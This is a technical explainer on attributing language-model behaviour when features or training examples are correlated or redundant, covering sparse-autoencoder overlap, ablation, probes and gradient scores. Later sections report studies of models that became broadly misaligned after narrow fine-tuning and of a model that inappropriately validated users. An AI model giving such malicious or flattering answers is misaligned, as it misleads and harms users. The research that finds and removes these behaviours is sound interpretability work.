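# Attributing Model Behaviour to Correlated Features and Near-Duplicate Training Data

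## Why correlated candidates are hard to tell apart

In machine learning, attribution means explaining a model's behaviour by scoring the things that might have produced it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups attribution methods by what they score: parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt; examples in the training data; or components inside the model. Separate research communities developed around each, but their techniques overlap heavily. A researcher removes or alters something and observes the output, computes a gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a very small change), or fits a simple linear model to the results of many alterations.

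A *candidate* is any internal feature, model component or training example that might drive the behaviour under study. Candidates often have near-copies. Two internal features may switch on for almost the same words, and a training corpus may hold several lightly edited versions of the same news story. The score for one candidate then depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about its near-copy, and two sound methods can give opposite results for the same pair.

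### Features, ablations and circuits

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. The numbers at any point inside the model are its *activations*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to approximate the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Training pushes that sum towards the original vector while keeping the number of non-zero entries low. An *SAE feature*, which some papers call a "latent", is one entry of the dictionary, with an activation on each token and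 a decoder direction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. When an SAE finishes training, its dictionary entries are only candidate features, because they have not yet been tested for either property.

The usual test is *ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value and measures the change in output. *Joint ablation* does this to several components at once. Activation patching instead writes in the value that the component takes on a different prompt. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally regard zero as an unprincipled choice unless it is the component's resting value, as it is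 for SAE features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. On ten two-option questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. When Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. Their activations were nearly constant from question to question, so zeroing had removed a steady signal that the answer depends on, and there was no sign that the neurons held anything about any particular capital, such as Paris. Even a well-chosen ablation can establish only whether a model uses a concept, not how it uses it (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

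A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers ask whether it is necessary (removing it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when the rest of the model is ablated). Barez and colleagues report that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve, partly because models have redundant pathways.

Retraining is the counterpart of ablation for training examples. The *leave-one-out effect* of an example is the change in behaviour from retraining the model without it. Zhang and colleagues note that this approach misses interactions between examples, and removing components one at a time has the same problem.

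### Three models with the same outputs

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Suppose two candidates, *a* and *b*, are each either off (0) or on (1), and are equal in every example the researcher has. Three models compute their output *f* in different ways. Ablating a candidate means setting it to 0, starting from *a* = *b* = 1.

| | Single-input model | Averaging model | Capped-sum model |
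|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | *f* = *a* | *f* = (*a* + *b*)/2 | *f* = min(1, *a* + *b*) |
| Output when both are off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when both are on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after ablating *a* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop after ablating *b* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop after ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for *a* and for *b*, both on | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

These models give the same output on every example in the data, so observation cannot tell them apart. A million more examples would not help if *a* and *b* still matched in all of them. A single example with *a* off and *b* on would distinguish the models, because their outputs would be 0, 0.5 and 1. When two candidates agree on 99% of tokens, only the remaining 1% can therefore show which one the model uses, so even a large dataset may contain little relevant evidence.

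Intervention helps, but ablating one candidate at a time fails on the capped-sum model. Removing either *a* or *b* leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Gradients also fail, because the sum with both candidates on is 2, well past the cap, so a small change to either has no effect on the output. Ranking candidates by single ablations or by gradients would therefore put *a* and *b* at the bottom, next to candidates that do nothing.

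Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller borrows a standard illustration. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if you take away either throw, so by the test "would the effect have happened without this?", neither throw caused it to break. Mueller recommends also running the test in the other direction, by switching a candidate on where it was off. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0, switching on either *a* or *b* alone raises the capped-sum model's output to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs matched cases of this kind, in which patching any single carrier of the information produces the effect, but ablating any single carrier does not remove it.

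Joint ablation finds the features that drive the capped-sum model if the replacement value is low enough. Suppose *a* and *b* are on in half of the examples, so each averages 0.5. A researcher who replaces both with their averages gets min(1, 0.5 + 0.5), which is still 1, and would wrongly conclude that the pair does not matter.

It is less clear how often real networks resemble the capped-sum model. Mueller wrote in July 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes in neural networks usually add up, as in the averaging model, so each has a measurable effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since reported both patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store,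 John gave a drink to" with the right name. They sorted the connections feeding into a component into logic gates, according to how the connections' effects combine. An OR gate behaves like the capped-sum model and an ADDER gate like the averaging model. Removing one connection from an OR gate changed the output very little, while removing two connections from an ADDER gate changed it much more than removing one.

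This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues labelled a connection as OR when it showed up in tests that restore an activation but not in tests that corrupt one. A small effect from a single removal therefore follows partly from the labelling. Their analysis of the search methods raises a bigger problem for everyday practice. Standard gradient-based circuit discovery, which estimates the effect of corrupting an activation, recovers none of an OR gate's connections. Greedy search, which tests and prunes connections in sequence, recovers some, and the search order influences which ones. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, both faithful to the model's output.

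*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in small networks trained on toy tasks. Several circuits could replicate a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. These experiments cannot establish how common the problem is in large models, but they show that it persists even when researchers can examine the whole network.

### Correlation in the data, redundancy in the model

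The example mixes two conditions that need separate names. *Correlated candidates* take similar values across the data, whether or not the model uses them all. For internal features, the data are the prompts on which the researcher records them. *Mechanistic redundancy* is a property of the model, in which several components can each produce the behaviour, so removing one changes little.

Correlation and redundancy can each occur without the other. In the single-input model, *a* and *b* are perfectly correlated but not redundant, because the model ignores *b*. If the capped-sum model is given data in which *a* and *b* vary independently, they are no longer correlated, but ablating one still has no effect when both are on.

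Correlation and redundancy need different remedies. More varied data breaks a correlation, so a researcher who suspects one should look for inputs on which the candidates behave differently. Mueller imagines one component that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. The two detectors may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but prompts from other domains would reveal their different roles. Redundancy requires interventions on sets of components. A correlational search can also miss it entirely, because some models contain backup components that become active only after the main one is removed.

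A finding about sufficiency is easy to mistake for one about redundancy. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer is Simba often made the model prefer Simba. Across three models of one to two billion parameters, overwriting all 12 had this effect in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough on their own. This kind of patching shows that there are several ways to change the model's answer, but not whether the model has several independent routes to its original answer.

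### Marginal association, conditional association and group effect

A candidate may "matter" in any of three senses. *Marginal association* is how strongly it goes with the behaviour when the other candidates are ignored. *Conditional association* is the association that remains once the others are known. The *group effect* is the change in behaviour when a set of candidates is removed together. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines versions of the first two in terms of prediction. A variable's marginal importance is how much it improves predictions over a model that always makes the same guess, and its conditional importance is how much it improves them over a model that already has every other variable.

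Either *a* or *b* alone predicts the output perfectly, so each has the highest possible marginal association. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so each has a conditional association of zero. The group effect of the pair is 1. All three results are correct, but they are the same for the single-input model, the averaging model and the capped-sum model, so a researcher could report all of them and still not know which model produced the data.

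The same split appears in simulations with noisier copies. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), one variable was a copy of another with a little noise added. A conditional score put both near zero, although the original did influence the outcome. Permutation importance, which scrambles a variable's values and records the loss of accuracy, divided the credit between them. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution score for dependent variables, attributes such disagreements to the scores measuring different things, and that seems right. The near-zero score is not itself an error, but reading it as "the model does not use this" is. This misreading is easy to make with language because words are so predictable from their neighbours. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) warns that a conditional score may mark a predictable phrase as redundant even when the phrase contributes to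 the model's predictive signal.

The word "marginal" adds to the confusion because it refers to the model in "marginal Shapley value" and to the data in "marginal association". A Shapley value is a score that averages what a candidate contributes over every order in which the candidates could be added. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the conditional version shares credit among correlated features, while the marginal version describes the model's functional form. For the single-input model, the conditional version gives *a* and *b* equal credit, and the marginal version gives *a* all of it.

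Sometimes no set of individual scores can be right. In the capped-sum model, switching on *a* or *b* alone is worth 1, and switching on both is also worth 1. No pair of scores, one for each candidate, adds up correctly in all three cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for networks that build their output as a sum of scored parts. When each part is a single input feature, the total error on certain functions cannot fall below a bound that, in the paper's calculations, grew rapidly with the number of features. When the parts are suitable groups of features, the error can reach zero. The paper describes the features as correlated, though in its theorem the dependence lies in the function, which multiplies features together, rather than in the data.

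A score for the group does not identify any one member. *MCIR* notes that naming one of two redundant candidates as the representative requires an asymmetric rule, attribution to the group, or knowledge from outside the data.

Suppose an auditor tries to stop a model from flattering its users by switching off a feature that is active whenever the flattery occurs. The flattery continues if the feature is *b* in the single-input model or either feature in the capped-sum model. In the capped-sum case, the auditor may wrongly conclude from this that the feature doesn't contribute to the flattery. Deleting one training document while its near-duplicates stay in the corpus can fail in the same way. Removing the whole correlated group works in all three models, but in the single-input model it also eliminates a feature that had no part in the behaviour and may be useful elsewhere.

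## How sparse-autoencoder features come to overlap

In the three toy models, *a* and *b* were given in advance. SAE features are learned in training, and the usual training objective does not require them to be distinct. Overlapping features sometimes achieve a lower loss than a dictionary with one feature for each concept.

### What training minimises

For each activation vector *h*, an SAE computes a list of feature activations *z* and a reconstruction *ĥ*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the training loss as

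*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α*R*(*z*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *R* is a penalty that keeps *z* sparse, and α sets its weight. The original design penalises the sum of the activations (their L1 norm). A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps only the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

Both designs limit how much is active on a single token, but not how many features represent the same concept. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. If the SAE has a feature for each direction, both have an activation of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2α. A single feature pointing along the sum reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the loss by 0.59α every time the word appears. In a TopK SAE,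 it frees a slot. The same arithmetic applies whenever a general concept and a specific one occur together, so training can favour several narrow features over one broad feature that would be easier to interpret.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues first described *feature splitting* in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023): one feature in a small SAE, such as "math", becomes several more specific features in a larger one, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for tokens beginning with L in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One fired on capital L and the other on lower-case l. A linear classifier using both features recognised an initial L clearly better than one using only a single feature. Scoring the two separately therefore credits each with only part of the letter's effect.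 This kind of splitting is fairly benign, though, because both features are easy to find.

*Feature absorption*, a term Chanin and colleagues introduced, is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on some of the cases it appears to cover, because more specific features include its direction in those cases. They first produced the effect in a toy setting, where each activation vector was a sum of up to four perpendicular directions and the SAE had four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When direction 1 occurred only alongside direction 0, the feature for direction 0 fired only if direction 1 was absent, and the feature for direction 1 output the sum of both directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

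Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern. One SAE feature fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. Ablation therefore identified the feature that carried the first-letter information. But someone relying on the feature's label would conclude that the identity of the word had driven the answer, and would give the general feature a score of zero on this prompt because it was off.

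Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser ones. They count a case only if the general feature is completely off and one specific feature has by far the largest effect, so the true rate is probably higher. All of their language-model evidence comes from a single spelling task. But absorption in their toy model requires only that a general concept is present whenever a specific one is, and ordinary categories have that structure too.

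### Duplicated directions

Splitting and absorption produce features that differ in content, but an SAE can also contain several features whose decoder directions are nearly the same. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that SAE features should be "atomic interpretable units", with one feature for each concept and one concept for each feature. It counts a pair of features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

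Redundancy was uncommon but very uneven across more than 600 SAEs. Zhang and Wang ranked features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activation on a token. In the most dominant quarter, between 0.2% and 3.8% of features had a redundant partner, depending on the SAE design. The worst case, an SAE with 65,536 features trained on a one-layer model of short stories, contained about 1.34 million redundant pairs.

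In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners as the average active feature. In standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, 26% of the top ten features had a near-copy within the top quarter. This concentration depends partly on excluding features that never fire, whose decoder directions can stay close to their random starting values and therefore match. In a separate count of pairs within each quarter, the top quarter held the most pairs in 72–83% of SAEs with those features excluded, depending on the similarity threshold, and in 45–67% with them included.

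Zhang and Wang suggest that dominant features have more near-copies because an SAE can spread a heavily used direction over several features. If only one of them fires on any given token, the reconstruction and the sparsity stay the same. Some training methods also penalise features that never fire, and duplication helps to reduce that penalty by putting more of the dictionary to use. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it or distinguish it from others.

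Zhang and Wang call the resulting pattern *feature sharding*, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, one feature might write "colour" when gendered language is nearby, another when the colour word has a particular grammatical role, and a third at a particular point in the discourse. Whenever colour contributes to the model's answer, only one of these features is active, and it receives all the credit. A researcher who labels that feature by the examples it fires on may then report that gendered language influenced the answer, even though the model was using colour.

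Averaging over prompts creates a different error. Suppose four such features each fire on a quarter of the prompts that involve colour. Ablating any one of them then has, on average, a quarter of the concept's effect, so all four may fall below the researcher's threshold. Unlike in the capped-sum model, ablating the active feature does remove its contribution on that prompt, unless later components compensate.

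In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, one feature fired on "the" and another in possessive contexts such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, with only 7 firings in common. Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction, at equal strength, to 18 prompts on which neither feature fired. Both raised the model's score for one chosen next word, by averages of 0.56 and 0.61. The two directions therefore have similar effects on the model's output, at least for that word and that family of prompts.

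### Three measures of overlap

Decoder similarity compares what two features write, and encoder similarity compares the conditions under which they fire. Activation correlation measures whether they fire together on a given set of tokens. The table shows that these measures can disagree completely. Its first row gives Zhang and Wang's measurements, and the "starts with S" rows are idealised calculations from the perpendicular directions used above.

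| Pair of features | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Firing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and possessives | 0.74 | 0.21 | Rarely |
| "Starts with S" and "short", separate features | 0 | 0 | Whenever "short" fires |
| "Starts with S" and "short", after absorption | 0.71 | −0.71 | Never |

In the absorbed pair, the encoder similarity is negative because the general feature has to switch off exactly when the specific one switches on. The pair also just passes the 0.7 threshold for redundancy, and its members never fire together, so on these measures it looks much like sharding. Zhang and Wang report that 21.5% of decoder-aligned pairs fire at largely separate positions, and some of those pairs may be cases of absorption. The threshold can also miss absorption. The real "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about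 five times the general feature's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

Zhang and Wang prefer to find duplicates by decoder similarity because they argue that the decoder determines a feature's meaning, while the encoder determines only when it activates. Across 95,206 pairs, decoder similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the similarity of explanations that a language model wrote for the two features. That supports using decoder similarity as a rough screen, but not as a test for individual pairs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of two SAEs by encoder similarity and by decoder similarity separately, and found that most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, though a smaller group matched different features depending on the measure.

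Decoder similarity is easy to compute because it needs only the SAE's weights, whereas activation correlation requires considerable data, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) notes. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens will fire only about 20 times in 10,000 tokens, too few to estimate how often it fires together with another rare feature. Activation correlation also mixes direct and indirect association, so some researchers build conditional-dependence graphs of SAE features instead.

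A low decoder similarity does not show that two features are unrelated. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) looked for features in one layer of Pythia-160M that drive features in the next. Each candidate link joined a target feature to two others, one already present before the layer and one that the layer's feed-forward part added. The team ablated the added feature and called the link strong if the target moved by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong links, neither source feature reached a decoder similarity of 0.7 with the target. High similarity was still informative, since 70% of links were strong when the added feature and the target reached 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. In a preselected sample from Gemma-3-4B, a smaller share of strong links, 53.6%, fell below the threshold. These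 comparisons run across layers, so they do not give an error rate for finding duplicates within one dictionary.

For attribution, a researcher can first search for near-copies of a feature by decoder similarity, then check their activations on the prompts under study. If the near-copies fire on different prompts, the researcher should add up their effects across prompts. If they fire together, the researcher needs to ablate them jointly.

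### What recurs across training seeds

An SAE begins training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a different seed gives a different set of features, an attribution to one feature may not replicate. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They treated a feature as present in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. By this standard, 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Another 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

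Stable features more often represented phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. Unstable features fired less often and mostly represented surface forms such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Masking unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than masking stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity.

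Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design mattered more. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed their inputs less accurately than TopK SAEs at comparable sparsity.

Individual unstable features rarely recur across training runs, but the space they span does. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that when many features share few dimensions, different SAEs represent the same space with different features, much as two people can describe a flat surface with different pairs of axes. They tested this on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In related tests,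 different seeds still recovered similar subspaces.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other seeds. This is weaker evidence than the toy plane, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, compared with 80% for stable ones. Two subspaces that large will overlap a good deal anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Still, a researcher whose attribution rests on unstable features has better grounds for reporting the subspace than any single feature in it.

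### Attribution graphs and the selection cutoff

Overlap also affects attribution graphs, which estimate how changing one feature would alter features in the next layer. Each link is a derivative computed before any intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that this method fails for TopK SAEs because it assumes that the same features stay selected after the intervention.

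A feature's *margin* is how far its score (its value before the TopK cutoff) must move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. Suppose *k* = 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 2.00 and 1.99. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.02. The second feature's activation drops from 2.00 to 0, and the third's jumps from 0 to 1.99. A standard attribution graph instead predicts activations of 1.98 for the second feature and 0 for the third.

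Such swaps are common. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. When it did, features entering or leaving the selection accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. To correct for this, Li adds the predicted changes to all the scores and selects again. On the main pair, this cut the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. With an SAE that keeps every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, so most of the problem comes from the hard cutoff.

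The corrected graph predicted the model's behaviour less accurately than the standard graph. On a subject-verb agreement task, its predicted activations gave an average error of 0.285 in the model's output, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features swap, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's real activations do. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed. The size of the change in the reconstruction suggests that the swapped features are often not near-copies, since exchanging two features with almost the same decoder direction would barely alter it.

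The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike than they are. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of another's and measured how much of the first graph the second could reproduce. The score was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, but it fell to 0.47 when the second graph kept only its own selected features. Restoring the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Two graphs with different features may therefore represent much the same computation, with features near the cutoff included in one and left out of the other.

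## Scoring internal features one at a time

A large SAE can have millions of features, too many to ablate one by one. Researchers usually rank them with a score that is quick to compute, then intervene only on the highest-ranked features. Three common scores are the difference in a feature's activation between two models or conditions, the feature's weight in a linear probe, and gradient attribution. These scores treat correlated features very differently.

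### Activation difference

This score is the difference between a feature's average activations under two conditions, such as before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow dataset). *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) applies the same subtraction to whole activation vectors from paired examples, which gives a single direction instead of a score for each feature.

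Two features that always fire together at equal strength get the same activation difference, even if the model uses only one of them. If two features write to the same direction but fire in different contexts, each gets only the part of the change that occurs in the contexts where it fires.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, averaged each feature's activation over 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 features whose average rose most. They then *steered* with each feature, adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations at every token. They selected the ten that most strongly pushed the original model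 towards misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting the same directions reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by activation difference. None of the nine features above it made the final list, while one feature on that list had ranked 573rd. Activation difference was therefore useful as a coarse filter, but a feature's rank was a poor guide to its causal strength. The toxic persona feature's change in activation also separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly. A correlated feature that the model ignored would have done so equally well, so the evidence for a causal role comes from the steering.

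Wang and colleagues also checked whether the ten features were copies of one another. The features' decoder directions were more alike than those of random features, but not equivalent. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors, so at least some of the ten have distinct effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same two-way steering check on open models, including Gemma 2 9B.

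### Probe weights

A linear probe is a regression that fits weights to predict a behaviour from the activations on each prompt. If a researcher fits a separate probe for each feature, the weight is the feature's covariance with the behaviour divided by the feature's variance. This weight measures marginal association, so two identical features both receive full weight.

A joint probe, fitted to all features at once, measures conditional association. When two features are identical, the data determine only the sum of their weights. If the sum is 1, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all fit equally well. A ridge penalty, which grows with the squared weights, selects the even split.

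Near-copies have a unique best fit, but it is unstable. If two features have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.99 the factor is about 50, which makes the standard error about seven times larger. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimated a similar factor for the projection of a model's activations onto each selected feature's direction, and found medians between 78 and 142 across four language models. At those values, the other selected features' directions together predict about 99% of the variation along a typical feature's direction, so a joint probe has very little independent variation to estimate that feature's weight from.

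### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of an ablation without carrying it out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, derive OpenAI's version from mean ablation. Let *L* be the model's loss on a completion, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. Let *a* be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *d* a feature's decoder direction, with length 1. Mean ablation moves the activation along *d* until its projection equals the average:

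*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*) *d*

The exact effect is *L*(*a*′) − *L*(*a*), which would require a separate run of the model for every feature. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with *g*·(*a*′ − *a*), where *g* is the gradient of the loss at *a*. Substituting for *a*′ gives the score:

δ = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

Suppose the projection *a*·*d* is 3, its average is 1 and *g*·*d* is −0.2. Then δ = 0.4, so ablation is estimated to raise the loss by 0.4 and multiply the completion's probability by about 0.67. One backward pass gives *g* for every token, after which scoring each feature takes only a few vector multiplications.

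The table shows all three scores for candidates *a* and *b* in the three toy models. Both candidates are 0 in one condition and 1 in the other. Gradient attribution here estimates how much the output would drop if one candidate were set to zero.

| Score for *a* and for *b* | Single-input model | Averaging model | Capped-sum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
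| Separate probes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Joint probe | Any weights summing to 1 | Any weights summing to 1 | Any weights summing to 1 |
| Gradient attribution | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Only gradient attribution distinguishes the models, because the other methods don't use information about how each model computes its output. It still gives both candidates zero in the capped-sum model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation is poor on such plateaus, and suggest refinements such as integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual activation. For the capped-sum model, this helps only if the path changes both candidates. If *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1, each scores 0.5, but if *a* rises while *b* stays at 1, *a* still scores zero. The true effect of ablating a single component can also be zero when a backup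 component compensates, and then even a perfect approximation of that effect would not reveal the ablated component's role.

### A score that depends only on direction

OpenAI's formula contains the decoder direction *d* but not the feature's own activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the SAE's encoder for simplicity and use the projection of the full activation vector instead. Two features with the same decoder direction therefore get the same score on every token, whether one, both or neither fires.

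Partial copies also share credit. The decoder directions of the two Pythia-160M features described earlier, one for "the" and one for possessives, have a cosine similarity of 0.74. If neither the loss gradient nor the activation's departure from its average has a component along the part of the second direction that is perpendicular to the first, the second feature's score is 0.74², or 55%, of the first one's, even on tokens where the second feature is off.

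This helps when an SAE spreads one concept over several features that fire on different prompts. A score based on each feature's own activation splits the credit among them, as averaged single ablations do, whereas δ gives each feature the full score. But adding those scores would overcount the effect, because they all estimate the effect of the same ablation. A list of the top 100 features may also contain far fewer than 100 distinct directions.

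δ can be positive in two ways. The direction may be active and support the completion, which is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a high score. Or the projection may be below average when raising it would make the completion less likely, so that the completion depends on the projection being unusually low. Reversing *d* leaves δ unchanged, so δ cannot distinguish a feature from another that writes the opposite direction.

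### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the score on two kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the first study, a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information had become misaligned more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions. Both completions in a pair came from the same prompt, which reduces the influence of whatever they share. For each feature, they averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's, and averaged over the pairs. In the second study, they used 148 pairs to examine a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately.

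In each case, they compared the top 100 features by this attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each feature from the two lists, away from the behaviour in the misaligned model or towards it in the aligned model, and graded new completions. In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

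The comparison somewhat favours attribution. The factor *g*·*d* in δ is the first-order effect of steering along *d*, so choosing features by this score partly selects for success on the later test. The test is not circular, though, because it used much larger interventions and newly sampled text, and half of it was run on a different model.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It fires most strongly on long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text.

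These results are good evidence that the provocative direction can produce both behaviours, but they do not tie the behaviours to one dictionary entry. Steering adds a multiple of *d*, so an exact copy would give identical results, and a near-copy with a cosine similarity of 0.74 would move the activations 74% as far along *d*. A strong steering effect therefore cannot show which near-copy was active when the model misbehaved. Steering the misaligned model away from the behaviour has the same limit, because subtracting *d* counteracts every feature that adds it.

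Steering is more informative when correlated features have different decoder directions. In the single-input model, raising *a* alone changes the output and raising *b* alone does not, however closely the two match in the data. A natural follow-up for the provocative feature would be to run the search for near-copies described earlier on the original prompts.

### Why probe weights and ablations disagree

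Guo and colleagues worked out exactly how a probe's prediction can differ from gradient attribution. They call the change in output that a linear probe predicts for an intervention ρ, and the average first-order effect that the gradients give α. The difference splits into three terms:

ρ − α = *s* + *c* − *e*

The first term, *s*, compares the slope a probe fits across prompts with the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term, *c*, arises because other parts of the activation vary along with the feature in the data, while the intervention leaves them alone. The last term, *e*, is the covariance between the size of the intervention and the model's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount but not necessarily for ablation, which makes a larger change where the feature is more active. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each term accounts for the whole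 gap:

| Term | Activation and output | Intervention | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | *x* is −1 or 1; output is *x*³ | Add 1 to *x* | 1 | 3 |
| *c* | Two copies of *x*; output is the second copy | Add 1 to the first copy | 1 | 0 |
| *e* | *x* is 0 or 2; output is *x*²/4 | Set *x* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The second row is the single-input model again, with the probe on the copy that the model does not use. The probe's entire error comes from a correlated feature. The third row shows that α can also be wrong. Setting *x* to zero changes the output by 0 or −1, so the true average is −0.5, which matches the probe. The decomposition explains why two predictions differ, but only a real intervention can show which is closer to the true effect.

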